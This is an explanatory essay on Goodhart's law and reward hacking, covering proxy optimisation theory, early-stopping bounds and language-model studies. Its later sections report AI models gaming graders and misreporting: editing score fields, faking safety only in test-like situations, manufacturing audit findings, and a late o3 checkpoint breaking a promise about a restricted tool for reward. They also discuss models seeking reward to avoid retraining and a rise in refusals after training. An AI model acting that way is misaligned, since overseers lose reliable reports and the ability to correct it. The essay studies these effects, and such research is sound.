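The odds are worse in larger systems. If a rail network has 10,000 settings, the best is again worth 0.9, and the proxy misjudges 100 of them in this way, then a misjudged setting will almost certainly score highest on the proxy. If the errors are as likely to affect good settings as bad ones, V then falls to that of an average setting. This is harmful if an average setting is worse than the current one. On a working railway, where most combinations of switches would be dangerous, it would probably be disastrous.

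This seems to be the strongest case for expecting harm when little is known about V. It requires the present state to be much better than a typical one, and the agent to be able to move far from it. If either condition fails, there is no general reason to expect V to fall rather than rise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper about extreme risks, also says the known mechanisms "do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful". It recommends testing a proxy under the pressure people intend to put on it.

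*Take Goodhart Seriously* calls for a limit on optimisation, which can be justified even if harm isn't the default. Suppose pushing a proxy further would gain 1 unit if all goes well and lose 10 if it doesn't. Stopping is then the better choice whenever the chance of harm exceeds one in eleven.

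## Where gains turn into losses in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Training changes the agent's *policy*, the probability it gives to each action in each state, so that the agent collects more reward.

When the reward is only a proxy (U), the target (V) may first rise during training and then fall, as it did on the island when the agent ran out of idle land. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern by treating policies as points and rewards as directions.

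### Policies as points

Suppose a robot spends 70 per cent of its time watering tomatoes, 20 per cent driving around and 10 per cent standing still. If each step of watering gives a reward of 1 and all other steps give 0, the robot averages 0.7 per step. If each step of driving gives −0.5 instead of 0, it averages 0.6. Both averages are weighted sums of the same frequencies, with different weights.

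Each policy therefore corresponds to a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, one for each combination of state and action. If later rewards count for less, later steps also count for less in the frequencies. The points for all possible policies fill a region that has flat sides and is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Each corner represents a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. A reward function gives each coordinate a weight, so the reward increases fastest in one direction. Two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if the angle between their directions, measured within the region, is zero.

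The region has edges partly because the frequencies must add up to 100 per cent. A robot that spends more time watering has less time for everything else, so every problem of this kind involves some competition for resources.

### Why the target rises, and why it may then fall

The island with shared land is a two-dimensional example of this. Here x is hectares of cropland, y is hectares of forest, and the region is the triangle where neither is negative and x + y is at most 20. The proxy is U = x, so its direction runs along the x-axis. The islanders' target is V = x + 2y, and its direction is at 63° to the proxy's.

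Karwowski and colleagues analyse *steepest ascent*, in which training always moves in the direction that raises U fastest. They expect most training methods to do roughly this. Starting from x = 2 and y = 10, steepest ascent runs parallel to the x-axis. V rises here because the angle between the two directions is under 90°, so any step along one is also partly a step along the other.

At x = 10 the path meets the edge x + y = 20. The fastest way to raise U is then to follow the edge, replacing forest with crops. A line pointing out of the region at right angles to the edge is 45° from the proxy's direction. V falls along the edge if its direction is on the same side of the proxy's direction as this line and more than 45° from the proxy's direction. The islanders' target is on that side, at 63°, so V falls.

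| Target | Angle to proxy | V at start | V on reaching the edge | V at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 2y | 63°, same side | 22 | 30 | 20 |
| 2x + y | 27°, same side | 14 | 30 | 40 |
| x − 2y | 63°, opposite side | −18 | −10 | 20 |

The target therefore does not always fall. For the islanders who prefer crops, the target is only 27° from the proxy and keeps rising along the edge. The target also keeps rising for islanders who consider the forest a nuisance, although its angle to the proxy is as large as in the first row.

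A realistic problem has many dimensions, and the path turns each time it meets another side of the region. Karwowski and colleagues prove that U never rises faster, per unit of distance, after a turn than before it. The outward lines of successive sides along the path also get closer to the proxy's direction, so smaller disagreements between U and V are enough to make the target fall. If a later side's outward line were only 20° from the proxy, even a target at 27° could start to fall. This explains why losses tend to appear late in training.

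### How often the fall occurs

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small simulated worlds, including square grids up to 14 squares wide, grids with a cliff the agent could slip over, branching trees, and worlds of up to 512 randomly connected states. In each world they drew two random reward functions and used one as the target. They made ten proxies by mixing increasing amounts of the other into it, then trained on each proxy at a range of optimisation pressures.

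V rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. They call the effect pervasive, but this figure counts any drop from the peak, however small, and small drops were much more common than large ones. A drop from the peak can also leave V well above its starting value. The figure also doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail, because designers don't choose proxies by mixing in random rewards.

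The experiments are better evidence about what makes a fall larger. In separate tests, falls were larger when the angle between proxy and target was larger (a correlation of 0.29), and slightly larger for agents that gave more weight to future rewards. The number of states made no significant difference, so there was no sign that the problem disappears in larger environments.

### Stopping before the fall

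Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for when to stop training, for a designer who knows that the angle between the proxy U and the target V is at most θ. At each training step, the designer divides the gain in U by the distance moved, then expresses the result as a fraction of the largest possible gain per unit of distance. Training should stop if this fraction is below sin θ, because the step would lower at least one target within angle θ of U. Goldilocks' Law, from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), doesn't include a stopping rule.

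On the island, the fraction is 1 until the idle land runs out and 0.71 along the edge. A designer who knows only that the angle is at most 63° has to stop on reaching the edge, because 0.71 is less than sin 63°, which is 0.89. Stopping there is ideal if the target is V = x + 2y, which peaks at that point on the path. It gives up 10 units if the target is 2x + y, and 30 if the forest is a nuisance. A designer who knows that the angle is at most 27° can continue to the end, because sin 27° is 0.45, which is less than 0.71.

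In the simulations, the rule prevented every fall but sacrificed a substantial share of the true reward. The average loss was about 10 per cent in the random worlds, 20 per cent in the trees, 30 per cent in ordinary grids and 44 per cent in the grids with a cliff. The losses varied widely. In the random worlds, half of the runs lost almost nothing, and in some runs stopping early left V higher than full training would have.

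The rule therefore suits cases where a fall would be much worse than a missed gain. It also depends on the designer's bound on the angle being right. If the designer believes the angle is at most 27° when it is really 63°, training on the island continues until the forest is gone.

Someone who can evaluate V at a high cost, for example by asking experts, can use those evaluations to estimate the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest collecting more evaluations at the stopping point and using them to improve the proxy. They prove that repeating this leads to the best policy for V if the proxy can be made as accurate as necessary.

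### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy U and a target V *hackable* if some change of policy raises U and lowers V. If no such change exists, the pair is *unhackable*, and a designer could optimise the proxy without a stopping rule.

They prove that this is almost impossible when the agent can use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random. The only unhackable pairs are then those where U and V rank all policies identically, and trivial ones where U or V is the same for every policy.

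The island shows why. If V = 2x + y, maximising crops gives the highest possible V. But adding one hectare of crops while clearing three of forest raises U by 1 and lowers V by 1, so the pair is hackable. Whenever the directions of two rewards differ even slightly, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other, and a point inside the region has room for a small step in any direction. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that rarely randomise, doesn't help, because both sets still contain points with room for a small step in any direction.

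If the agent instead has a finite list of policies, such as all those that never randomise, Skalse and colleagues prove that every target has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor a copy of the target's ranking, provided that at least two policies on the list behave differently. They prove this by gradually turning the target's direction until two policies tie. With a finite list, the first tie occurs before any pair has swapped places in the ranking. If policies vary continuously, even the smallest turn reverses some pair.

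Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner when clean. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, meaning that raising the proxy never lowers the true value, because any increase in the proxy is at least 1 and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone, worth 1, above cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.

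If the robot can also randomise, it can toss a coin to choose half of all days for cleaning the attic, which is worth 0.5 on both the two-room proxy and the target. Cleaning the kitchen every day is worth 0 on the proxy and 1 on the target. Allowing randomisation has therefore made the two-room proxy hackable, although the rooms and their values are unchanged.

To use this result as a guarantee, a designer has to know how V ranks the available policies and be sure that the agent can't use any others. That is a lot to know, particularly because training usually passes through policies that randomise. The absence of a guarantee is much less informative, because a hackable proxy can still be safe to maximise from a given starting point, as it is for the crop-loving islanders. Their case is a counterexample to the reasoning of Skalse and colleagues, who conclude that learned rewards are "almost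 certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, since it also counts behaviour with a high V and a low U that training on U would be unlikely to find.

### Proxies that correlate with the target in ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from what designers are more likely to know. They choose a reference policy, such as typical human driving, and call U an *r-correlated proxy* if its correlation with V is r > 0 across the states and actions that this policy visits. They call such a proxy hackable if maximising it leaves V lower than under the reference policy.

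In a simulation of motorway traffic, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as the cars behave like human drivers. Self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway moved freely, but the cars on the ramps remained stuck.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, so it allows more guarantees. For instance, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that a proxy corrected by its method can't be hackable under this definition.

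Laidlaw and colleagues' own guarantee limits how far the new policy may depart from the reference. They measure this by the *χ² divergence*, which takes the change in how often the agent visits each combination of state and action, squares it, divides it by the old frequency and adds up the results. With gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

gain in V ≥ (1/r) × (gain in U − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

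The proof uses the quantity u − r·v, where u and v are the standardised proxy and target. Under the reference policy, its average is zero and its variance is 1 − r². Changing the policy can move the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the reference policy times √χ², so the average of u − r·v under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Rearranging this gives the bound.

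Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case exactly. Writing g for the gain in U, they find

gain in V ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²).

The first term is the gain that the regression formula predicts for selection from a fixed pool. The second is the most that gain could be reduced by everything U doesn't capture. Both bounds are positive exactly when g² > (1 − r²)·χ², so they guarantee an improvement in the same cases, but Liu and colleagues' bound guarantees a larger one.

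University admissions can show how conservative these guarantees are. We can treat admission as a single decision, with a random choice of applicants as the reference policy. Admitting a share q of the applicants then gives a χ² divergence of 1/q − 1. The table assumes normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9, much higher than the earlier exam's 0.6.

| Share kept | Gain in V if U and V are jointly normal | Guaranteed gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed gain, Liu and colleagues |
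|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 1.26 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 1.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 1.86 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 2.40 | −1.86 | −1.78 |

The guaranteed gain is highest when the university keeps about a fifth of the applicants. With a correlation of 0.6, no cutoff guarantees a gain, although keeping the top 1 per cent would raise V by 1.6 standard deviations if scores and V were jointly normal. A correlation alone doesn't rule out that the highest scorers are exceptions to the overall trend.

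Both bounds also require that the new policy never does anything the reference policy never did. In the island's records the correlation was 1, but the guarantee covers only policies that stay within those records. An agent that stayed within them would farm 4 hectares, the most on record, and V would be 24. That avoids the disaster of clearing the forest, but it is less than the 30 the agent could have reached safely.

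Even within familiar behaviour, the bound may be useless for finding improvements. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r between 0 and 1, there are problems in which some policy improves both U and V, yet the bound never rises above zero. An agent that maximised the bound in such a problem would do no harm, but its designer could not be sure of any improvement.

### What to penalise

The bound suggests training an agent on U minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The usual penalty instead uses KL divergence and measures only how differently the old and new policies act.

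The χ² divergence penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than the KL divergence does. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed rewards, the change with a KL divergence of only 0.02 has a χ² divergence of about a million.

The other difference is that the new penalty covers the states the agent reaches as well as its actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time than the reference policy led to blood glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on actions alone, there is a problem in which the penalised proxy rises while V falls below its reference value. This distinction doesn't arise for a language model that writes one answer to a prompt, because the answer is both its action and the outcome.

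The penalties were tested in five simulated tasks. The table gives the median V over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher values are better.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
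| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, V fell below its reference value in every task. With the χ² penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy, V rose in every task. In traffic and glucose control, the gain was about 85 per cent of the improvement from training directly on V. In the pandemic task it was only 11 per cent, because the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns and the penalty couldn't correct for that omission.

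These results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because the table uses the best penalty strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by measuring V. Someone using a proxy because they can't measure V would have to set the strength another way. In theory they could calculate it from r, but they would need to know r.

Liu and colleagues instead trained agents directly against the worst target that the assumed correlation allows. They tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case result. Their agents did better in the worst case than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, as expected from their training. A more informative test used 1,000 randomly drawn targets at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. Their agents also had a higher average V in this test over a wide range of correlations,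 and their results varied less.

They also found a weakness in the earlier method. The χ² divergence is too complicated to calculate exactly, so both methods estimate it with a second network that learns to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues trained this network only briefly in each round, and their agents still sometimes did things the reference policy never did. Training the network for longer made this much rarer.

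If the designer knows which features V depends on but not their weights, Liu and colleagues' method can rule out many implausible targets and make the agent less cautious. This version did best when the list of features was right, but lost its advantage when the list omitted features V depended on.

There is still no principled way to choose r without measuring it. But measuring r is easier than bounding the angle, as early stopping requires. To measure r, people only need to judge V for a sample of what the reference policy already does, whereas the angle depends on every policy the agent could learn.

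## What training on a grader selects for in language models

With language models, researchers can measure the target as often as they like by letting a second model define it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this in 2022 to find out what happens to the target, V, when somebody optimises a learned grader. Their target was the score of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used the gold model to label 100,000 comparisons between two answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Each smaller model served as a proxy, U, for a language model to optimise.

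They optimised U both by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning. To compare the two, they measured how far each moved the answers away from the original model's, using d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 for 64 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. The gains in V followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: gain in V = d·(α − β·d)
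reinforcement learning: gain in V = d·(α − β·log d)

Here α and β are positive numbers that Gao and colleagues fitted to the results. If β were zero, V would rise linearly with d, much as the regression formula predicts for normally distributed scores. So β measures how quickly V falls below that line as optimisation against the proxy increases.

On these curves, overoptimisation begins long before V falls below its starting value. The best-of-n curve returns to its starting value at four times the divergence at which it peaks. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, V peaks when n, the number of answers scored by the proxy, is about 1,400, and returns to its starting value when n is about 200 billion.

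Reinforcement learning can move a model much further than best-of-n. OpenAI reported that in its early work on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of about 10 before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 answers to get that far. On Gao and colleagues' second curve, a model trained to twice the divergence at the peak keeps 92 per cent of the gain in V, and one trained to about 7.4 times that divergence has lost all of it. A developer who stops somewhat late therefore loses little of the gain, but one who never checks V could lose all of it.

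Larger proxies and more labelled comparisons let V rise higher before it fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty acted only as early stopping, because V at a given divergence was about the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues also tried a language model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. It gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise more. This is mild evidence that a more capable optimiser doesn't always overoptimise more, though both models were very small by today's standards.

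Later work has made the fall look less regular. Zhang and colleagues needed artificially heavy tails to produce a collapse, and Gui and colleagues rarely found any decline with ordinary reward models. Developers now also train models on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Such a check may work perfectly until a model finds a way around it, so there is no particular reason to expect a smooth curve.

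### Gains that don't come from the proxy

If V rises while a model trains on U, U may not be the cause. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) tested this by training models on mathematics problems with rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer. The table gives the gains for one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| What the training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
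|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 |

A random reward is uncorrelated with correctness, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero, yet V rose by 21.4 points. Shao and colleagues traced much of this gain to the model's existing habit of working through problems by writing code without running it. The model did this in about 65 per cent of answers before training and over 90 per cent afterwards, even with spurious rewards, and it was more accurate when it did. The training algorithm limits how far each update can change a probability, and this limit happens to favour whatever the model already does often. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

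The same rewards often failed with models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, which had no such helpful habit for training to amplify. So the result doesn't mean that rewards are irrelevant. Rewarding the Qwen model for correct answers gained 7.7 points more than rewarding it at random, and this difference is a better estimate of the proxy's contribution than the full 29.1-point gain. An experiment on a proxy therefore needs a comparison model that receives the same amount of training on something else.

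### When good behaviour spreads

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI included such a comparison when they tested whether rewarding good behaviour in some situations would improve it in others. They selected fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations to test these traits in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering, and wrote criteria for judging the replies. In one conversation, a warehouse director wants brighter lights on 620 robots within 50 minutes for a VIP visit. A good reply avoids updating the whole fleet just for appearance.

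They then trained two models with the same amount of computing power. The first received only OpenAI's standard mix of training tasks. For the second, the new conversations replaced 5 per cent of that mix. On held-out conversations of the same kind, the first model scored 0.406 and the second scored 0.607.

That gain was on something close to the proxy. The more important test used 53 other evaluations of safety, honesty and usefulness, which had different formats and different graders. The second model did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

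Two further runs make it unlikely that the model improved only because the evaluations resembled its training data. When Jagadeesh and colleagues left out all conversations about health and science, the model still improved on evaluations of health advice. When they trained it only on conversations about health, it improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. In one of these, the coding tasks were impossible to complete honestly, and the model's score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

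As another control for the problem that *Spurious Rewards* raised, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore came from what the grader rewarded, not from extra training or the subject of the conversations.

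This outcome would have been hard to predict from correlations. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average rank correlation of only about 0.11. The correlation for the new traits' score was higher, at 0.25, but still weak. Correlations among finished models reflect how developers happened to train them, so they don't show what happens when somebody rewards one trait directly, just as past correlations between exam scores and knowledge don't show what coaching for the exam will do.

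One drawback is that the model refused more requests after training. The share it refused rose from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday conversations. Refusals don't explain the main result, since the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only cases where neither model refused. The model did not become less capable. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose from 23.4 to 30.5 per cent.

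It is harder to tell whether V rose or only a wider range of proxies did. A model that recognises evaluations might behave better only in them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real users, which makes them harder to recognise, and the model did better on 14 of those. But the average improvement on these 16 was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 for the full set. I therefore treat 9.1 as an upper estimate of the benefit to ordinary users.

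The trait-trained model was also harder to push into giving bad medical advice. When Jagadeesh and colleagues put an instruction to act as a bad medical adviser before the health questions, the standard model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. The trait-trained model was similarly resistant to later training on harmful medical advice, but there they compared it with a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so any reinforcement learning might have had this effect.

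In *Beneficial Trait RL*, an independent replication of the study, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main findings with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with two other models. They suspect that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

### Two kinds of reward for the same task

The choice of grader can determine whether training on a proxy also selects for its target. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) set out to train a model to investigate other models and find their hidden faults. They first scored each investigation on its own, either by how concerning its findings looked or by whether it identified a fault they had planted. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't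 established.

A judge then compared two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and rewarded the better one. This was more robust, but training also had to include targets with no planted fault to keep false alarms rare, because an auditor that always reports a fault is never wrong if every target has one.

The best version of the auditor spent half its training on avoiding false alarms. It scored 72.7 for quality, compared with 68.0 for a much larger model, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. The realism of its investigations also rose, from 4.6 to 14.0, although no reward measured realism separately. Realism improved along with the proxy, as science and social studies did in the Indian schools.

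### Shortcuts behind a steady score

A rising score on the intended task doesn't rule out a growing problem elsewhere. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes four training environments with deliberate loopholes that nobody told the models to use. A model could earn more reward by behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests, by overstating its confidence in its answers, by copying text to score higher on an automatic metric, or by changing a score field it had access to.

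The models often found the shortcuts anyway. In some cases, their performance on the ordinary task stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common, so a developer who watched only that performance would have seen nothing wrong. If V is doing the task well, V stayed the same or rose in those cases. If V also includes honesty about how the model did the task, V may have fallen, and the performance score would not have shown this because it didn't measure honesty.

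The shortcuts spread to other tasks only to a limited extent, but they did pass to student models trained on the original model's outputs. In several cases they were harder to remove from a model that had learned them through reinforcement learning than from a student that had copied them. The environments were built to be exploitable, so the results show that training can select for shortcuts but don't measure how often it does so in practice.

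### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

When a grader rewards the right behaviour, a model disposed to behave well and a model disposed to seek the grader's approval will act the same way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI describe a way to tell the two apart. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They measure this by changing the belief and checking whether the behaviour changes.

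Simply telling a model what the grader likes works badly, because a capable model may not believe it or may treat it as a test. Researchers instead train the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe the grader's preference as an established fact. The documents never describe how AI models respond to that preference, so the model has no example response to imitate.

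A model that learns its grader prefers a certain coding style might conclude that users prefer it too and adopt it for their sake, so teaching it only the grader's preference wouldn't show whom it is trying to please. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and switched to that style. The documents therefore always describe two parties with opposite preferences.

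Suppose the choice is between two equivalent ways of writing a list in Python, a "comprehension" and a loop. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy learns the reverse. The *grader gap* is

share of comprehensions in the first copy − share of comprehensions in the second copy.

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 35 per cent, the gap is 45 points. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with users has a negative gap. Any general tendency to use comprehensions cancels out because both copies have it.

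Højmark and colleagues checked the measure by training three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party the model had been trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second cheating model, built on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned the habit less thoroughly.

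They then applied the measure to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which trained capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, although the trend was stronger in some than in others. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and European law, the gap stayed small and changed comparatively little, so training had not just made the model more responsive to authority in general.

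Coding style is harmless, so a second version of the test used honesty instead. The model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
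| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was far less honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted results, but more honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. More training had made V depend more on what the model thought U was. Whether that is good or bad depends on the grader and on whether the model is right about what the grader wants.

Reward-seeking also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. A reward-seeking model may score well on an honesty test because it has correctly predicted that the test rewards honesty. If developers train it against the dishonest behaviour they find, it may learn only that graders now penalise that behaviour.

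The rise may not be a general effect of reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the measurement on Olmo 3 and did not replicate the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The replication was one person's course project, and the o3 result comes from a single run, so neither shows how common the pattern is. The measure also covers only the situations in which researchers apply it, and a model might think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation.

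### Which habits spread during training

The *behavioural selection model* is the simplest theory of how training could produce reward-seeking. It treats a language model as a mixture of habits and motives that compete to influence its behaviour. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of them were active when the model earned a high reward, whether or not the developer wanted them.

Suppose a coding model earns reward for passing tests, and a few of the tests are wrong. A model that tries to write correct code will lose reward on the faulty tests. Three other kinds of model will pass every test: one that wants reward, one that has a separate habit for each type of test, and one that has a different long-term goal and seeks reward now to avoid being changed. All three earn the maximum reward, so reward alone can't determine which of them training produces. The result depends partly on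 what the model was like before training. Training also stops well short of the maximum, so the aim of writing correct code may keep most of its influence on the model's behaviour despite the faulty tests.

*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy model. Let p be the share of attempts in which a model reasons about its grader, and let s and t be its average reward with and without that reasoning. If training moves in the direction that raises average reward fastest, the log-odds of the habit, log(p/(1 − p)), change at a rate proportional to

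p·(1 − p)·(s − t).

Training selects for a habit according to the covariance between the habit and the reward, as in the Price equation. If attempts with the habit earn 0.2 more reward on average, the covariance is 0.05 when half of all attempts show the habit, 0.018 when a tenth do, and 0.002 when a hundredth do. A rare habit spreads slowly even when it works well, because it appears in few attempts and so is seldom rewarded.

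This delay matters because the model is meanwhile getting better at each task without thinking about the grader. If it learns to do a task well this way, t catches up with s and reward-seeking stops spreading. Reward-seeking wins on a single task only if it starts with a large enough advantage, or if the model improves at reward-seeking quickly enough to gain one.

Training on many different tasks can favour reward-seeking over narrower tricks. A trick for one kind of coding problem is of little use elsewhere, but working out what the grader rewards may help with every task, so progress on each task also strengthens the habit on the others. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the tasks are varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs, and the relationship is nearly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.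 This may be because, in the short formula, a rare habit needs roughly ten times as much accumulated advantage to take over if it starts ten times rarer, and transfer from more tasks can provide that advantage.

The prediction assumes that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills. *Physics of RL* presents both assumptions as hypotheses to test. In the discussion of the post, one reader pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely without being reward-seeking, so variety in training should favour any generally useful habit. Honesty might be one such habit if graders across many fields reward it. The OpenAI study of beneficial traits is consistent with this. Another reader thought the theoretical model should account for the training needed to learn a habit. If reasoning about the grader helps only a language model that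 already has the skill for each task, it may not be worth learning.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it in actual reinforcement learning. It too predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

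*Spurious Rewards* reports that the Qwen model wrote out code more often after training even when the reward was random. A habit can therefore spread without any link to reward if the update rule favours what is already common, so a habit's high frequency after training doesn't prove that the grader rewarded it.

### Is a reward-seeker an adversary?

A model that seeks reward for its own sake is an indifferent maximiser, or at least an imperfect one. The late version of o3 behaved like one, usually keeping or breaking its promise depending on which it believed would earn the reward.

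This doesn't rule out an adversary, because an adversary that has to keep U high would do the same. It would act differently only when several actions earn the same reward, as with the tied candidates in the pool of five. The comparisons between users and European law come closest to testing this, since the grader's preference played no part in them. A model hostile to users would have consistently gone against their preference, and the small gaps show no sign of that. But the choice was only about coding style, so this is weak evidence about cases where harm is possible.

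An indifferent reward-seeker still gains from the grader's errors, as the actor does in Turner's argument. A developer who relies on the grader may therefore need to plan for the worst error the model could find.

The answer is different for a model that seeks reward to protect another goal. Højmark and colleagues' measure deliberately doesn't distinguish this model from one that seeks reward for its own sake, because both follow the grader while it has power over them. One way to separate them would be to offer a high reward for behaviour that would obviously lead developers to retrain the model. The model that seeks reward for its own sake should accept, and the one protecting another goal should decline.

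The two kinds may also behave differently once nobody is grading. The first kind then has no reward to pursue, and its behaviour is hard to predict. *Physics of RL* suggests that it might behave well, for instance by considering what a good grader would reward if there were one. The second kind would pursue W. If W has nothing to do with what people want, this model is also indifferent to V, and it will lower V wherever W and V need the same resources. It is an adversary in the strict sense only if a low V is one of its goals.
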